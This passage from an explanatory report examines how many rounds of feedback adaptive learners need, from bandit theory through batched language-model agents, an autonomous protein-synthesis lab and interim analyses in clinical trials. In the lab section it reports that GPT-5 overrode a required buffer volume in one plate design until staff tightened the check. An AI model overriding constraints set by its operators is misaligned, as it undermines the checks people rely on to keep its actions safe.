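up to logarithmic factors. In the hard case, a coin toss before each batch decides which of two options pays 1 throughout that batch, while the other pays nothing. Each toss is independent of the last, so the results so far are useless and the player expects to collect T/2. But one option will by chance win more of the tosses, and its lead is on the order of T/√M. With six batches, which allow five changes of plan, the proof gives an expected regret of at least 118,000.

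With K options and T steps, a fully adaptive player's regret is on the order of √(KT). A player who must set batch lengths in advance needs about T/K batches to match that, or 500,000 for two options and a million steps. If the player can choose the lengths along the way, the proven minimum is about √(T/K) batches, or roughly 700 in the same example, but it is unknown whether that many would be enough.

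Slow drift lies between the stable and adversarial cases. *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) considers a player who may observe only B of the T rewards while the average rewards drift by a total of V. Ignoring the number of options, its algorithm has regret of order T × (V/B)^(1/3), so halving the regret takes eight times as many observations. With a total drift of 1 over a million steps, the formula gives a regret of 100,000 for 1,000 observations and 10,000 for a million.

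Irregular reviews are a separate problem from changing rewards. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) keeps the average rewards stable but lets someone else set the batch boundaries, as when a developer reviews the agent's results whenever there is time. The agent still achieves the usual regret, up to logarithmic factors, if no batch is much longer than all the earlier ones combined. Some schedules that break this condition have higher regret, but the five-batch schedule for stable options breaks it and still comes close to the optimum.

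### Five switches in a million steps

A developer might let the agent see every result but limit how often it changes from one option to another. With stable options, a handful of switches is enough. Simchi-Levi and Xu (2019), in *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints*, proved that with K options and at most S switches, the best achievable regret grows with T as

T^(1/(2 − 2^(−q))), where q is (S − 1)/(K − 1) rounded down.

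With two options and five switches, q is 4 and the regret is about 1,250, the same as with five batches.

Because of the rounding, an extra switch often does not change how fast regret grows. Comparing all K options once more takes K − 1 switches, and a smaller addition may not be enough. With ten options, regret grows as T^(2/3) for any limit from 10 to 18 switches, and a limit of 19 lowers this to T^(4/7). Near-optimal regret takes on the order of K log log T switches, so if every switch needs approval, the number of approvals grows with the number of options.

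With adversarial rewards, five switches achieve very little. Altschuler and Talwar (2018) showed in *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* that the best achievable regret is of order T√(K/S), up to logarithmic factors. The player can reach this rate by dividing the T steps into S blocks of T/S steps and using one option throughout each block. Treating each block as a single step gives an ordinary adversarial bandit with S steps, which has regret of order √(KS). Each block contains T/S of the original steps, so the total regret is of order (T/S)√(KS) = T√(K/S).

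The table compares the two cases for two options and a million steps, with K, constants and logarithms omitted. The retained share is again based on a loss of 1,000,000 without feedback and 1,000 with full adaptivity.

| Switches allowed | Regret, stable options | Regret, adversarial rewards | Retained share, adversarial rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,250 | 447,000 | 55% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 90% |
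| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 99.1% |
| No limit | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

Five switches therefore leave about 360 times as much regret with adversarial rewards as with stable ones. Even the 55% share overstates what five switches are known to achieve. A player who tosses a coin at the start and keeps the same option throughout loses at most 500,000 on average, and the formula is too rough to show that five switches do any better. The formula could instead overstate the regret, because the lower bound that Altschuler and Talwar proved is smaller by a factor of log^(3/2) T, or about 50.

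Switching matters less if the player can see what the other options would have earned. Altschuler and Talwar found that regret then falls as T log K/S, and about √T switches, or 1,000, are enough for the optimal rate. A developer could provide this information by running every repair strategy on a copy of each fault. But an opponent who reacts to the player's earlier choices can force a loss proportional to T on any player with a limited number of switches. This is a serious problem for an agent that defends against attackers.

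If switches are unlimited but each adds as much loss as one failed repair, the player has to balance switching losses against regret. With blocks of 100 steps, it switches at most 10,000 times and has a regret of order √(100T), which is also 10,000. Shorter blocks would increase the switching losses, and longer ones would increase the regret. The total loss is of order T^(2/3), compared with √T, or 1,000, when switching adds no loss. Dekel, Ding and colleagues proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) that no method can improve on T^(2/3) by more than a logarithmic factor.

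In Dekel and colleagues' hard example, the losses of all options rise and fall together, and one option is always slightly better than the rest. A good result may mean that the player has found the best option, or only that every option is doing well at the moment. The player can tell these apart only by comparing results shortly before and after a switch, so what it learns depends on how often it switches. If the fluctuations were independent from step to step, the player could use each of the K options for a long time and compare the averages, switching only K − 1 times. Dekel and colleagues also showed that an opponent can force any algorithm that guarantees regret of order √T over T rounds to switch about T times, up to logarithmic factors.

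*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) gives the exact rate, which is lower than K^(1/3)T^(2/3) by a factor of log^(2/3)(2 + T/K). Keeping one option throughout each block is therefore not quite optimal. Gan's algorithm switches at random times within blocks and gives more weight to the results nearest each switch. For two options and a million steps, the logarithmic factor is about 5.6, but the guarantee also contains a constant of 310, so the improvement is theoretical at this scale.

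### Judging a task by its features

Smooth rewards make a small number of rounds more effective. If a nearly correct choice earns nearly as much as the best one, an early batch of rough trials loses little reward and narrows the search. In *Batched Nonparametric Contextual Bandits* (2024), Jiang and Ma show that about log log T batches are enough for the optimal regret in a class of problems where the better option depends on the situation. The player learns a rule for each group of similar situations and has to divide the groups more finely with each batch, because keeping the same groups throughout is strictly worse.

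A reward that depends on completing a whole chain has the opposite effect. Opening seven of the eight records on a path earns nothing, just as a partly finished 20-step repair earned nothing. If someone can check and reward intermediate steps separately, the agent can at least track its progress, though it still has to take the steps in order.

Reversibility matters for a different reason. The bandit theorems assume that a mistake loses at most one unit of reward and leaves all later choices open. Deleting the only copy of a log file violates both assumptions. For such an action, having the relevant results beforehand matters more than the total number of rounds. A plan could contain hundreds of reversible steps in one batch and still need a new round just before the deletion.

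A real task usually combines several of these features, and the most demanding one is likely to determine how many rounds the task needs. In the table below, "theorem" means the result holds in the mathematical model, and "inference" means the result extends the theorems to practical tasks.

| Feature of the task | What it implies for M | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel: the agent can list all useful questions in advance | 2, one round to ask and one to act on the answers | Theorem, immediate from the definition of a round |
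| Ordered search among n possibilities | Any M works, with about n^(1/M) tests per round | Theorem |
| Chained: k look-ups, each depending on the last | k; with k − 1 rounds the cost rises to the order of n/k | Theorem |
| Stable options | About log log T, or roughly five for a million steps | Theorem |
| One change at an unknown time | At least T/(4R) to keep expected regret below R | Theorem |
| Adversarial rewards | About T/K with preset batches, and at least about √(T/K) with flexible ones | Theorem |
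| Changes of a kind the developer can foresee | Few approvals, if an approved policy already covers them | Inference |
| Smooth reward | About log log T | Theorem |
| All-or-nothing reward after H steps | At least about H/log_A N, with A actions per step and N attempts | Theorem |
| Reversible actions | Large batches are acceptable, so M can be as small as the other features allow | Inference |
| Irreversible actions | A new round before each one whose correct choice depends on earlier results | Inference |

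## Language-model agents that act in batches

The theorems above give the number of rounds a task requires when the agent uses every result well. Language-model agents often plan badly and misread results, which is another reason they need feedback. Researchers therefore have to measure how much these agents lose by acting in batches.

A reactive agent, such as ReAct, chooses one action per call to the model and receives the result before the next call, so M = T. A batched agent gets several actions from each call and carries them all out in order before calling the model again, so each call is one round.

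Developers mostly use batches to save money. Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), and each action and its result add another 200. Over 50 actions, a reactive agent reads 345,000 tokens, because it rereads the growing history before every action. An agent that chooses five actions per call reads 65,000.

### Five actions per call

Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of agent on three benchmarks in *As Expected?*. ALFWorld has household tasks and ScienceWorld has school science experiments, both described in text. In EB-Habitat, a simulated robot carries out household tasks using camera images. The batched agent could choose up to five actions per call. A third agent had the same limit, but it predicted the result of its actions and stopped the batch when an observation contradicted a prediction.

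The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over two or three models. Token use is relative to that of the reactive agent, with input and output tokens weighted by price.

| Benchmark | Reactive | Batched | Batched with checks | Tokens, batched | Tokens, batched with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 88.8 | 83.6 | 88.6 | 57% | 65% |
| ScienceWorld | 89.4 | 82.6 | 88.9 | 41% | 69% |
| EB-Habitat | 66.9 | 56.6 | 67.8 | 38% | 71% |

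Plain batching lost 5 to 10 points, typically because one action failed and the agent went on as if it had worked. In one ScienceWorld run, the agent planned to put a cup in an oven, switch the oven on, wait and inspect it. The oven door was closed, so the cup never went in, but the agent still switched on the oven and waited. In another run, the agent failed to fill a cup with water but still added sugar and tried to mix the two.

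The loss varied between models. On ScienceWorld, GPT-5.5 fell only from 94.3 to 92.9, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 86.5 to 76.0. On EB-Habitat, however, the higher-scoring model lost more. Qwen3.6-Plus lost 11.5 points and Qwen3.6-Flash lost 9.2. Both lost the largest share of their score on the long-horizon tasks, where Plus fell from 58.3 to 42.2 and Flash from 33.4 to 19.7.

The batched agent's score was 94% of the reactive agent's on ALFWorld, 92% on ScienceWorld and 84% on EB-Habitat. These ratios would equal the share of the benefit of adaptivity that batching retained only if an open-loop agent scored zero, and Zhu, Che and colleagues did not test one. If an open-loop agent scored 40 on EB-Habitat, batching would have retained 61% of the benefit. If it scored 55, batching would have retained only 13%.

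The experiment also covers only fairly frequent feedback. An ALFWorld task allows up to 50 actions, so a batched agent limited to five actions per round still has at least ten rounds if it uses them all. The plain batched agent's limit stayed at five throughout, so its results do not show how quickly the loss would grow with batches of 10 or 25.

### Stopping when a result is unexpected

The agent with checks writes a short prediction next to each action, such as "the oven is now closed". After each action, a separate program compares the prediction with what happened. For text, it measures how similar the two are in meaning and lets the batch continue if the similarity is above 0.6. For images, a vision-language model checks whether the two match. If the check fails, the agent discards the rest of the batch and makes a new plan from the latest observation.

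This recovered almost all of the loss while using 29% to 35% fewer tokens than the reactive agent. Over 28 combinations of benchmark, model and planning method, the average difference from the reactive agent was 0.05 points (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.43). The interval is somewhat too narrow because many of the 28 comparisons share models and tasks.

A simpler rule is to replan only when the environment reports a failed action. Zhu, Che and colleagues tested it with one model on each text benchmark. The rule recovered about 30% of the loss from batching on ALFWorld and half on ScienceWorld, while the predictions recovered nearly all of it. Some actions evidently succeed without having the effect that the rest of the plan depends on.

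Flexible batch lengths barely helped in the bandit problems. Stopping early helps more here because household actions in a batch depend on earlier ones, so one failure can make all the later actions useless. Each trial of a repair strategy, by contrast, is informative whatever happened in the trial before. The agent with checks also sees every result, like a learner limited only in how often it can switch policies.

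Actions that only gather information are safer to batch. The agent made no predictions for actions such as opening a drawer to look inside, because it could not know what it would find. It could do several of these in a row, but then had to replan before changing anything. In another test on ALFWorld with DeepSeek-V3.2, a batch could include information-gathering actions up to the usual limit, but it ended after the first action of any other kind. The agent solved 127 of 134 tasks, the same number as the reactive agent, while using 15% fewer tokens. With unrestricted batches of five, it solved 121.

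The checks often end batches early, which adds rounds. In the text environments, about a third of the checked predictions were wrong. On EB-Habitat, 71% were wrong, so about 29% of all actions ended a batch early. Some of these interruptions were unnecessary, because the vision-language model was correct on only 82% of a sample of 300 cases. If a developer required human review after each mismatch, a 20-action task would have about six interruptions at the EB-Habitat rate.

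A check also comes too late to prevent an irreversible mistake, such as deleting the wrong log file.

### Replanning intervals for a robot

*Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) included an open-loop baseline. A robot arm had to put objects into a basket or onto a plate while following rules about their order, such as placing the red box before the grey one. A vision-language model listed which objects to pick up and where to put them, and conventional software worked out how to move the arm. Three models were each tested on four tasks, giving 12 scenarios, each with 50 random starting layouts.

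In each trial, all the planners began with the same plan. The open-loop planner never revised it. The others revised it whenever an action failed, and two of them also revised it at regular intervals. Wang and colleagues capped the number of plans, with a higher cap for shorter intervals. The table shows the caps for a task with seven objects, which takes 14 actions. The completion rates are unweighted averages over the 12 scenarios, calculated from the paper's detailed results. In the last column, replanning every two actions counts as full adaptivity because Wang and colleagues tested no shorter interval.

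| When the robot gets a new plan | Most plans in a 14-action task | Tasks completed | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| After a failed action | 2 | 40% | 50% |
| After a failed action, or halfway through the task's length | 4 | 50% | 82% |
| After a failed action, or every two actions | 14 | 55% | 100% |

Making four plans therefore kept about four-fifths of the benefit of making fourteen. This is a rough estimate, and one unusual scenario affects it. When Llama-4-Maverick had to pack coloured boxes, it completed 80% of trials if it replanned only after a failure but 31% if it replanned every two actions. Without that scenario, four plans kept 75% of the benefit.

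Replanning after a failure put all the objects in the right places more often than the open-loop plan in all 12 scenarios, by 21.7 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of them. Replanning did not help the models obey the rules about order, because a planner with only one chance to revise could correct few such mistakes.

Replanning every two actions gave the highest completion rate in 10 of the 12 scenarios, but the advantage was statistically significant in only two. Wang and colleagues conclude that the interval has no substantial effect. Their tests were too weak to establish that, because with 50 trials per planner and completion rates near 50%, a difference must be about 20 percentage points to be significant. If the interval made no difference, the shortest one would come first in about four of the 12 scenarios. The averages suggest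 that shortening the interval does help, but that each further reduction helps less.

More frequent replanning also gives a model more chances to spoil a good plan, so the planners normally received their previous plan and a note of which actions had worked. Frequent feedback was much less useful when Wang and colleagues withheld this information from the two planners that replanned at regular intervals. Completion was lower in 21 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 28 points. With replanning every two actions, Gemini-2.5-flash's completion rate in the box-packing task fell from 78% to 18%.

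Nothing in these scenes moved unless the robot moved it, so the feedback mostly corrected the planner's own errors. In a deterministic problem, open loop is as good as closed loop only if the planner makes no mistakes. The three models, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash and Llama-4-Maverick, all date from 2025 and are far weaker than current ones. A stronger model would probably write a better first plan, so replanning would add less. Frequent replanning would help more in scenes where people or objects move on their own, which is why Wang and colleagues left such scenes out.

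### Limits on the number of turns

Most other experiments limit how many turns an agent may take, where a turn is usually one action and its result. For a reactive agent, this limits steps and rounds together. An agent with 50 turns instead of 200 gets less feedback but also does less work, so either could explain a lower score.

*NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a written specification and an empty folder and asked them to build a complete Python library. There were 104 such tasks, and an agent's score was the average share of the original library's tests that its version passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose steadily as the turn limit increased from 50 to 200, and barely rose after that.

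Without a limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 182 turns on average. A limit of 50 therefore stopped it just over a quarter of the way through a typical task, while a limit above 200 seldom affected it. The levelling off at 200 turns shows where this agent usually considered its work finished. Nobody tested whether it could have done the same work in fewer, larger batches, so the result does not show that an agent needs 200 rounds of feedback to write a library.

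Better feedback still helped after extra turns had stopped helping. When Ding and colleagues let the agent see the tests while it worked, its score rose from 40% to 59%, and the number of libraries that passed every test rose from 3 to 18.

GPT-5 averaged only 78 turns and scored 22%. It often stopped to ask the user whether to continue, but nobody was there to answer. In 84.5% of tasks it never declared the work finished. The experiment therefore penalised an agent for seeking approval without testing how well it would have worked if someone had answered.

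Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *CODA-BENCH* that the same model can need very different numbers of rounds for the same tasks. Their agents had to find the relevant files among an average of 980, then answer questions about the data. The table shows GPT-5.5 in three scaffolds (harnesses).

| Scaffold | Average rounds | Correct answers | Found exactly the right files | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
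| Codex CLI | 6.8 | 60.3% | 74.9% | 381,000 |
| OpenHands | 18.1 | 59.7% | 82.1% | 155,000 |
| Mini-SWE-agent | 32.5 | 61.1% | 83.0% | 101,000 |

Codex CLI got about as many answers right as Mini-SWE-agent while using roughly a fifth as many rounds. It used about 56,000 tokens per round, compared with 3,100 for Mini-SWE-agent. One explanation is that Codex CLI did much more in each round, for instance by running a script, itself a small policy, that searched many folders at once.

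This was not a controlled test of the number of rounds, because the scaffolds also differ in their instructions and tools and may not count rounds in the same way. The scaffolds with more rounds were better at finding the right files, the part of the task most like following a chain of references, but they did not produce more correct answers.

Extra rounds did not make up for a weaker model. With OpenHands, Kimi-K2.6 used 39 rounds and answered 44% of the questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4.7 used 24 and answered 49%. Zhang, Fan and colleagues suggest that an agent that starts with the wrong file cannot recover by improving its code.

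### More attempts or longer attempts

An agent can use extra computing time to make more attempts at a task or take more turns within each attempt. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) call the number of independent attempts "sampling breadth" and the number of turns per attempt "interaction depth". They measure the probability that at least one attempt succeeds within the turn limit, a metric that Zhai and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026.

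Adding depth (more turns per attempt) adds rounds, while adding breadth (more attempts in parallel) only makes each round larger. Eight attempts of ten turns each take 80 turns in total, but only ten rounds if they run side by side. Breadth is useful only if someone can tell afterwards which attempt succeeded and the attempts do not interfere with one another. Eight agents can each try to repair a separate copy of the payments program, but they would interfere with one another if they all worked on the live system.

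Zhu, Jin and colleagues measured how the number of attempts and the turn limit affect small models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with many turns. The trained models did better at every number of attempts, but their advantage depended on the turn limit. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B succeeded within eight attempts, before and after training with GRPO, a standard method.

| Task | Full turn limit | Quarter of the limit, before training | Quarter of the limit, after | Full limit, before | Full limit, after |
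|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a frozen lake without falling in (FrozenLake) | 70 | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| Writing programs (DeepCoder-MT) | 10 | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| Calling software tools (BFCL) | 24 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| Querying databases (InterCode-SQL) | 10 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

Training raised success on every task when the agent had all its turns, but with a quarter of them it gave no advantage and sometimes made the model worse. Tight limits make some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks impossible, but that cannot explain the results on the programming and database tasks, where the agent submits a complete answer every turn and a perfect agent could always succeed on the first turn.

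The training had mainly taught the models to recover from errors. Zhu, Jin and colleagues put both versions of the model in identical situations and compared the quality of their next actions. The trained version did better in only 47% of the programming situations and 43% of the frozen-lake situations. When the previous action had been a mistake, those figures rose to 67% and 66%. The trained version's success depends on seeing its mistakes and having turns left to correct them.

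Agents perform better under a turn limit if they have trained under one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues trained models with a limit that varied at random between 10% and 100% of the full number of turns, and told the models the limit. Compared with ordinary training, this raised the success rate by 7.5 percentage points at a quarter of the turns, 5.3 at half and about 1.3 at the full limit. On the programming tasks, with a quarter of the turns, Qwen3-4B succeeded 34.0% of the time before any training, 29.2% after ordinary training and 38.1% after training with varied limits.

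If a developer restricts an agent to a few rounds after it was trained to work without interruption, the result will probably understate the share of the benefit that an agent trained for those conditions could retain. The evidence comes from models with four and eight billion parameters, and larger models may depend less on such training.

### Turns with a simulated user

In *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a turn is a user's message followed by any amount of work by the agent, which can edit files and run programs many times before it replies. Four turns are therefore more like four meetings with a developer than four actions.

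The benchmark has 72 software faults to repair, 22 of which involve two linked issues. A language model plays the user. The simulated user's first message may be vague or suggest the wrong cause, and it reveals more after each turn, depending on the agent's reply and the test results. Wu and colleagues based the changes in its style on 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant. The table shows the share of tasks that three of the eleven agents had solved by a given turn.

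| Agent | 1 turn | 2 turns | 4 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 76.4% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 70.8% | 81.9% |
| Average of all eleven | 17.8% | 38.5% | 61.9% | 71.9% |

Which agent performs best depends on the number of turns. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks in one turn, and GPT-6-Astra solved the most in eight. A developer who plans to give an agent only one turn should therefore not choose it by its results after many turns.

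Averaged over all eleven agents, four turns gave 82% of the improvement between one turn and eight. The agents received feedback from the program throughout, even within a single turn. The extra turns mainly gave them information that the user had held back, and no agent could be expected to fix a second issue before anyone had mentioned it. The 82% is therefore not the share of the benefit retained with four rounds of feedback. Improvement also flattened after the fifth turn partly because tasks with a single issue ended there.

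The user's messages affected how many turns an agent needed. On the 50 tasks with a single issue, Wu and colleagues compared the usual changeable user with one who always described the problem clearly and suggested the right cause. GPT-6-Astra averaged 2.5 turns with the clear user and 2.9 with the changeable one, counting a turn without code changes as half. Two of the three other agents tested also finished sooner with the clear user, while Kimi-K3 took slightly longer. Clear and correct users are rare in practice, and only 0.7% of the sessions in which the code changed contained five consecutive clear and correct turns on the same issue.

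### From environment feedback to human approval

In these experiments, agents benefited greatly from seeing the results of their actions, but they did not always need to make a new decision after each one. Batching hurt most when agents continued a sequence of actions after one had failed. It hurt little or not at all when they were gathering information, or when an automatic check stopped a batch that had gone wrong. For the payments program, this suggests that an agent could read many files and run many tests in one batch, as long as it looks at the results before it changes anything important.

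No person approved anything in any of these studies. The batched agents and the robot started each new plan themselves, and nobody could reject it. A person who reviews a plan may reject a good one, let a bad one through or improve it, and any of these would change the score even if the number of rounds stayed the same. The simulated user in *UserSWE* supplied information but did not decide whether a plan was safe to carry out. Some systems, such as Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI, do ask people to approve plans and risky actions.

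Approval also takes time. The robot's scene stayed the same while the model wrote a new plan, but a payments program may change during the hours before a developer replies. An agent that replans every five actions would wait for approval at least ten times in a task of 50 actions. If it also stopped at every unexpected result, it would wait more often, and at times the developer could not predict.

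The developer could instead approve the checking rule once. That would keep the scores in the first table, but it would let the agent replan without limit, and the developer would see none of the new plans. To measure how much this freedom helps, an experimenter would have to hold the total number of actions and the automatic checks constant, and vary only how many new plans the agent may adopt and whether a person has to approve them. The robot study comes closest to this, since it compared one, two, four and fourteen plans, but its planners with more plans also had more chances to repeat a failed action.

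## Laboratory experiments and clinical trials run in rounds

A software agent can often see a test result within seconds. In a laboratory or a hospital, a result may take a day or several months, so researchers plan many trials at once and wait for the results before planning more.

*Budgeted Batch Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Batch Sizes* (2017) points out that testing a whole batch of designs in a wet laboratory can take no longer than testing one. In the protein experiments described below, each mixture usually incubated for 20 hours. A scientist who waited for each result before choosing the next mixture could have tested about 220 in six months. In that time, the laboratory tested more than 28,000 in six rounds.

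The bandit theorems compare players who take the same number of steps. In a laboratory with a deadline, extra rounds leave time for fewer experiments, so full adaptivity can do worse than batching.

Waiting for each result before choosing the next experiment still makes each experiment more useful. Many automated laboratories use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiments. *Dynamic Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2011) cites earlier work in which running experiments in batches generally did worse than running them one at a time, especially when there were few experiments in total. *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization* (2025) tested batches of up to five experiments per variable. Running one experiment at a time gave the fastest improvement per experiment, but the largest batches reached competitive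 results in about a twentieth of the computing time.

Part of the loss from batching is avoidable. An algorithm that fills a batch with the highest-rated candidates may pick many near-copies of one promising mixture, as *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) explains. One remedy is to choose candidates one by one, lowering the rating of any that resemble those already in the batch.

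### Six rounds of protein synthesis

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells by combining DNA with lysate (the working contents of broken-open cells) and reagents such as salts, buffers and energy sources. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed over 36,000 such mixtures in six rounds over six months. The cost of making a standard fluorescent protein fell 40%, from the previous record of $698 per gram to $422.

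In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, GPT-5 began each round by designing plates with 384 small wells. Each plate tested 78 mixtures four times alongside controls. Software checked that the robots could carry out each design. The robots then mixed and incubated the reactions and measured the protein, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

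| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without any experimental data | A starting point |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 | Lower cost, similar yield |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra reagents that GPT-5 had suggested | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, a computer, the paper behind the previous record, more detailed data, better DNA and lysate | Passed the record for 384-well plates |
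| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same set-up as round 4 | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A rubric for selecting designs | Similar reaction cost, higher yield |

These rounds add up to about 28,000 mixtures on 480 plates, but the paper gives overall totals of 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates.

GPT-5 passed the record for small wells in the fourth round. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the 40% improvement came three rounds and two months after the model got its new tools. That figure comes from tests that staff ran by hand in 2-millilitre tubes. The previous record also came from tubes, which let in more oxygen than small wells and usually yield more protein. Another mixture, which cost $430 per gram in tubes, gave nearly three times the previous record's yield in small wells, although its results there varied widely between repeats.

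It is unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's use of feedback. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* notes that the DNA and lysate improved at the same time as the model gained its tools. Cost per litre of mixture fell by about 23%, and yield per litre rose by 27%. Most of the 23% must have come from using less lysate and DNA, which had made up more than 90% of the earlier cost. But the laboratory's standard workflow, rather than GPT-5, set the amounts of both, at 25% lysate instead of the previous record's 30%, and 5 units of DNA instead of 8.7. GPT-5's main contribution was therefore to find mixtures that gave a high yield with those smaller amounts.

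People also did much of the work that made later rounds possible. Early in the first round, variation between repeats of the same mixture exceeded 40%, which GPT-5 criticised in its notes. Staff diluted some stock solutions and replaced others, and typical variation fell to 17%. GPT-5 kept suggesting reagents that the laboratory did not stock, so staff asked it to rank them and bought those they could find. Ginkgo's staff also wrote the robots' protocols, prepared the materials, and loaded and unloaded the machines.

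Each plate design went through automatic checks, and GPT-5 wrote twice as many designs as each round needed because some failed. In the first three rounds, a second language model, playing a senior scientist, scored the designs that passed. Its scores did not clearly identify the better designs, and costs kept falling in rounds 4 and 5, when the laboratory selected valid designs without scoring them.

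Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws, which wasted the plates but harmed nobody. In one, GPT-5 overrode the required volume of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, and staff then tightened the check. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose.

Smith and colleagues optimised the mixtures for one protein in one system. When they tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, a standard gel test showed six, and a second test detected nine. They did not repeat the project with a different number of rounds. A single round of 28,000 mixtures would have shown how much the feedback helped, and a run with one plate per round would have shown how much more it could help, though 480 such rounds would take at least 400 days. Without these comparisons, nobody can calculate a retained share.

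### Clinical trials with interim analyses

Clinical researchers have a much older way of adapting in rounds, the group-sequential trial. Patients join in successive groups, and statisticians compare the treatments after each group's results come in. The trial can stop early if the new treatment clearly works or has little chance of proving effective. The number of rounds, M, is the number of analyses, including the final one.

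Each analysis is another chance to mistake luck for an effect. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulates trials of a useless treatment, each analyzed ten times. If researchers declare success at the first p-value below the usual 5% threshold, 19% of the trials end in a false success. They need a stricter threshold at each analysis to keep the overall false-success rate at 5%.

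Pocock's rule uses the same threshold at every analysis. O'Brien and Fleming's rule is extremely strict at first and relaxes towards the usual threshold at the end. Both rules apply to the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment has no effect. With five analyses, Pocock's rule requires a p-value below 0.0158 each time, while O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds are 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.0085, 0.0228 and 0.0417.

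Suppose a trial with one final analysis needs 1,000 patients to have a 90% chance of detecting a worthwhile effect, roughly a rise in the recovery rate from 45% to 55%. The table applies the chapter's calculations for three analyses to this trial. The third column converts the thresholds into the percentage-point lead in recovery rate that the new treatment needs.

| Rule and analysis | Patients so far | Lead needed | Chance of success at this analysis if the treatment works as hoped |
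|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock, first | 384 | 12 | 39% |
| Pocock, second | 767 | 8 | 34% |
| Pocock, final | 1,151 | 7 | 17% |
| O'Brien–Fleming, first | 339 | 19 | 6% |
| O'Brien–Fleming, second | 677 | 9 | 53% |
| O'Brien–Fleming, final | 1,016 | 6 | 31% |
| Single analysis | 1,000 | 6 | 90% |

A lead of 15 points at the first analysis would stop the Pocock trial but not the O'Brien–Fleming trial. A final lead of 6.5 points would count as success in the O'Brien–Fleming trial and in the trial with a single analysis, but as failure in the Pocock trial. Many clinicians find that failure hard to accept, which is one reason to prefer O'Brien and Fleming's rule.

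If the treatment works as hoped, the trial needs on average 721 patients under Pocock's rule and 799 under O'Brien and Fleming's, instead of 1,000. If the treatment does nothing, the averages are 1,139 and 1,014, because these versions stop early only for success. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020) puts the typical saving from O'Brien and Fleming's rule at about 15%, and says that a group-sequential trial that never stops early usually recruits about 10% more patients than a conventional one.

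Of the tests that check after every patient, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest patients, and it would need about 570 on average with the same error rates. Measured by patients saved when the treatment works, three analyses keep an estimated 65% of the benefit of full adaptivity under Pocock's rule and 47% under O'Brien and Fleming's. Two rounds kept far more of the benefit in the two-option bandit, but there a player without feedback could lose half of all the reward. A trial with a single analysis already gives a reliable answer, so feedback can only reduce the number of patients it needs.

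*Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials* (He, Cro and Billot, 2025) finds that the saving grows quickly up to about four analyses and slowly after that. Checking after every patient is often impossible. The ADRENAL trial of a steroid for septic shock measured death within 90 days, so waiting for each result before enrolling the next of about 3,600 patients would have taken almost 900 years.

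An early look at the data may also be nearly useless. The HYPRESS trial of the same steroid planned three equally spaced analyses under O'Brien and Fleming's rule. He and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 1.9% chance of stopping at the first analysis, even if the drug worked as hoped. Better timing would have raised that chance to 27.6%, but reduced the average number of patients by only 3.7%.

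Stopping early for success makes a treatment look better than it is, because trials that benefited from luck are more likely to stop. In another of the chapter's simulations, with up to ten analyses, the true effect was 0.35 but the average estimate in successful trials was 0.53. Bad luck can also hide a real effect. In *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs*, Pawel and Held (2026) simulated an experiment with a real effect. After about 20 observations, the evidence favoured no effect by more than three to one, and an analysis at that point would have stopped the experiment with the wrong answer. Soon after 50 observations, the evidence favoured a real effect by more than ten to one.

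### What a monitoring committee may decide

In many trials, the sponsor (the company or institution running the trial) leaves the interim results to an independent data monitoring committee of clinicians and at least one statistician. The committee recommends whether to continue, modify or stop the trial, and the sponsor decides. US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research without patients' consent, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) strongly recommends one when patients are at risk of death or serious illness.

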